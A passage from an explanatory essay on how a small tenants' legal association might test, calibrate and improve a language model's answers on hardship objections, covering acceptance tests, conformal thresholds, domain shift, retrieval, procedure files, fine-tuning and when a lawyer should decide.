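The association has to choose the number of cases and the permitted number of errors before it starts. If it began with 59, found an error and kept adding cases until the results looked good, the 95% would no longer hold.

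The test can also reject a good model. A model with a true error rate of 1% has only a 55% chance of getting through 59 cases without an error. A test that allows up to two errors in 124 cases would pass the same model 87% of the time, so the larger test is worth considering if cases are easy to get.

These numbers come from the Clopper–Pearson bound, which gives the highest error rate still plausible given the number of errors observed. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, used the same bound to choose thresholds for three small models. They randomly split 1,172 science questions in half, set a threshold on one half, tested it on the other, and repeated this 500 times. They aimed to keep the error rate at or below 10% in at least 95% of the trials.

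Qwen3-4B got 12.6% of the questions wrong without a threshold. With a threshold, it answered 84.9% of them and got 7.0% of those wrong on average. But the error rate exceeded 10% in 11% of the trials, about twice the permitted share. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small number of questions. They also compared 100 possible thresholds and calculated the bound on the same questions, which is another likely cause. The association avoids this problem by using new cases. Chance variation in the test half probably also contributed.

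### Sets of possible answers

Conformal prediction is a related method that usually returns a set of answers. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, describe how it works for multiple-choice questions. Each case with a known answer gets a score equal to 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct answer. If 90% of the sets should contain the correct answer, the n scores are sorted from lowest to highest, and the threshold is the score at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up to a whole number. The set for a new question includes every answer whose own score is no higher than the threshold.

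With 99 cases, the threshold is the 90th score. Suppose it is 0.85, so an answer needs a probability of at least 0.15 to be included. If the model gives 60% to "six months", 25% to "three months", 10% to "nine months" and 5% to "one month", the set contains the first two.

*Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) points out that a set with several answers is less useful when a system must give one answer or none. For the association's yes-or-no question, a set containing both answers would mean that a lawyer should look at the case.

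The guarantee applies to the average over all cases. Sets could contain the correct answer 98% of the time for ordinary tenancies and 60% of the time for rare ones, and the average might still be above 90%.

### Why a threshold may fail elsewhere

Conformal methods and the 59-case test both assume that future cases are exchangeable with the test cases, meaning that shuffling the old and new cases together would not change the probability of any result. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) also sets its thresholds on separate questions, but claims no such guarantee when the new questions come from a different source.

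Lin and colleagues tested what happens when the assumption is false. They set the threshold on one subject from a multiple-choice benchmark and tested it on another, for all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects. The target was to include the correct answer 90% of the time. All 16 models, which are now old, fell well short of 90% on some pairs, and several fell short on more than half.

Even within one domain, a change in the mix of cases can make a threshold unreliable. When Salem and colleagues changed the proportions of easy and hard questions, a single threshold exceeded the 10% limit in up to 47% of trials. To fix this, they set a separate threshold for each level of difficulty. On the original mix, Qwen3-4B then stayed within the limit in all 500 trials, but it answered only 47.8% of the questions.

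Separate thresholds also need more test cases. To be 95% confident about five types of case at once, the association would need 90 error-free accepted cases of each type, or 450 in total.

In a thinly covered domain, the same detector score can correspond to a very different accuracy than in a well-covered one. When a model gives the same answer ten times, that answer might be right 99% of the time for German notice periods but only 60% of the time for the small country's, where the model often applies the German rule instead. A threshold set on German cases would accept these wrong answers.

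Lin and colleagues propose giving more weight to the test cases that most resemble questions from the new domain. Their method needs some of the new domain's questions but not the answers. It raised the median result for all 16 models, though it also made the sets somewhat larger. However, it relies on similar questions having similar scores. German tenancy questions would get a lot of weight for the small country because they look similar, even though the model is right about German law and wrong about the small country's. Reweighting is therefore no substitute for local test cases that experts have answered.

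The association should repeat the test whenever the developer updates the model, the law changes, or it starts advising a new group of tenants. Changing the prompt can also make a new test necessary, since Salem and colleagues had to recalibrate their thresholds after changing theirs. Between tests, a lawyer could check five randomly chosen accepted cases a week, which would produce a new sample of 59 in about twelve weeks.

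### Missing facts and rules

If the model fails the test, the right remedy depends on what the model is missing. The association can use its first 100 cases to look for the gap. It should not use the test cases for this, because adjusting the system to fit them would make the test too easy.

If adding the relevant statute to the prompt corrects most of the wrong answers, retrieval is the obvious remedy, and the source documents are easy to update when the law changes.

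But the search has to find the right documents. In this example, it should exclude German law, which a search by meaning would return constantly. The association should then repeat the whole test with the search running, because models can fail even when given documents, as in the Polish procurement exam. Irrelevant articles also made some forecasts worse.

### Missing methods

A model may have the rules but lack a method for applying them. With a worked procedure for hardship cases, it could check whether the doctor's letter predates the notice, look for other suitable housing nearby, and only then compare the two sides' interests.

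*SkillCorpus* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such procedures help agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. The researchers collected about 821,000 public instruction files and kept 96,401 after removing duplicates, unsafe files and files without a suitable licence. For each task, their software searched this collection and gave the agent at most two files.

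On SkillsBench, a set of 87 tasks, the average success rate across four combinations of model and agent software rose by 7.5 percentage points with the files, from about 10% without them. The gain was only 1.5 points on the GDPval tasks, where scores were already above 80%.

The gains on SkillsBench depended on whether the collection had a suitable procedure. The search software scored the relevance of the best-matching file to each task, and this score correlated with the gain at 0.31 to 0.40. Average gains ranged from 2.2 points for the tasks with the poorest matches to 25.1 for those with the best. Task difficulty doesn't seem to explain the difference, because the relevance score was almost unrelated to how well the agents did without the files. But even a correlation of 0.40 accounts for only 16% of the variation in gains, so a good match doesn't guarantee a gain on any particular task.

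Public procedures are also unevenly spread across fields. More than half of the files concern software, data, writing or computer infrastructure. In the combination with the largest overall gain, the files made almost no difference on the four mathematics tasks and the nine finance and economics tasks, for which the collection contained little useful material. Someone would need to write procedures for a domain that has few.

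The wrong procedure can do harm. In one run, the files turned 19 failures into successes but also turned two successes into failures. Wang and colleagues attribute the two new failures to procedures that didn't fit the task. A program could check the results of the SkillsBench tasks, so the study is only indirect evidence about judgment.

### Missing local practice

Sometimes the model has the statute and a sensible procedure but still disagrees with local lawyers, and the lawyers can't fully explain why. In those cases, the lawyers' past decisions may be more useful than their explanations.

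In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) compared expert mathematics tutors' explanations of their decisions with a language model's. Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert tutors about how they respond to a child's mistake and turned the interviews into a three-step guide. Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o 320 short tutoring conversations, each with a novice's reply and an expert's reply to the same mistake, and asked it to write down the experts' decision steps. Its eight-step guide included acknowledging the student's effort and asking questions that lead the student to the error.

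GPT-4o then used each guide to reply to 122 new mistakes, and graded the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness, care and sounding human. The guide from recorded replies scored 0.25 points higher than the guide from interviews. In a second experiment, people without tutoring experience wrote the replies. Without a guide, they scored 0.84 points below the experts on average. With the interview guide, they scored 0.43 points below. With the guide from recorded replies, they scored 0.09 points above the experts, but this difference was not statistically significant.

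The improvement over the interview guide was mainly in how caring the replies sounded. The difference in usefulness, the measure closest to what a tenant needs from legal advice, was not statistically significant in either experiment. When GPT-4o used the guide made from experts' recorded replies, it also scored higher than those experts, so the scores may partly measure encouraging language instead of expertise. As a check, eight experienced tutors rated 40 of the replies, and their ratings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.71 overall but only 0.54 for usefulness.

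There is a lot of text about teaching mathematics, and a guide that GPT-4o wrote without seeing any conversations did about as well as the interview guide. In a thinly covered domain, the model would have much less to start from, so the method might need more examples. Even in tutoring, results were unstable with one to three conversations, and an older, weaker model got no benefit from the guides it wrote.

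Recorded decisions can also be used to train a classifier directly. Gienapp, Potthast and colleagues (2025), in *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs*, trained classifiers to judge whether a document is relevant to a search topic. For each topic, they trained a separate copy of an existing document-ranking model on one person's judgments. About 128 judgments per topic were enough to make the classifiers more reliable than prompted language models.

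Using 128 judgments was less effective on unfamiliar material. Precision, the share of documents labeled relevant that were actually relevant, was close to perfect on collections similar to the ranking model's original training data, but averaged only about 0.70 to 0.75 on a collection unlike that data. The collections differed in other ways too, but the result suggests that a thinly covered domain may need more than 128 judgments.

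A classifier like this could help the association with one narrow, recurring question, such as whether a medical letter is strong enough to support an objection. But it would give no reasons and would copy any habitual mistakes in the lawyers' decisions.

### Further training on domain text

If a model lacks a whole language or a large body of knowledge, prompting may not be enough. Training on more text clearly helped with Wolof, and probably with Taiwanese law. But extra training in a domain doesn't always make a model better at tasks in it.

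In *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, Keng and Sun (2026) compared the general model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with UltraMedical, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained further on medical text. One task was to choose the correct definition of a medical term from five options. The other was to decide whether a word in a patient's record was jargon that a layperson probably wouldn't understand.

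| Task | General model | Medical model |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the definition | 76.1% | 74.1% |
| Recognising jargon | 58.8% | 53.1% |

The difference on definitions could be due to chance, but the difference on recognising jargon is too large for that. The medical model tended to label ordinary words in medical records, such as "tablet" and "addiction", as jargon. It was also more overconfident on both tasks, which makes a threshold based on its confidence less reliable.

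The study compares only one pair of models. They differ in their training methods as well as in the amount of medical text, so the medical text may not be the cause of the difference in their results. Keng and Sun tried to train a better-controlled version, but it wasn't reliable enough to use. Performance on jargon tasks is also weak evidence of how well a model handles diagnosis or treatment.

Further training is therefore a last resort for a small organization. It costs more than changing a prompt and is harder to update when a rule changes. The model may learn to repeat new facts without applying them, as happened with the cancer findings. Training also changes the model's confidence, so the association would have to set and test its threshold again.

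### When a person should decide

A person should decide any case that the detector rejects, and any case of a kind that the test didn't include. If the association tested the model only on tenants who live alone, for example, the detector may well accept a case about a family with a disabled child. Someone therefore has to list the kinds of case the test covered and check new cases against that list.

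A person should also make the decision when the file lacks important information, such as how confused a tenant seems face to face, because no threshold can make up for information the model never received.

Cases on which experts disagree need a person's judgment for a different reason. If three lawyers would file an objection and two wouldn't, agreeing with the majority doesn't make the model right. The tenant can at least ask a lawyer for reasons, question them and get a second opinion. The model can still help by listing considerations on both sides, preferably after the lawyer has formed a first opinion, so that it doesn't influence that opinion.

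For many thinly covered domains, the test may cost more than it saves. The association needs about 218 cases, 100 to set the threshold and 118 to test it. Having three lawyers judge each case at €60 each would cost €39,240. The model would then handle about half of all new cases and save €60 on each, so the association would need about 1,300 new cases to recover the cost, even if the model made no mistakes. At 100 hardship cases a year, that would take 13 years, and the law would probably change before then. The association would do better to keep paying the lawyer and use the model for things she can check quickly, such as finding the relevant section of the statute.
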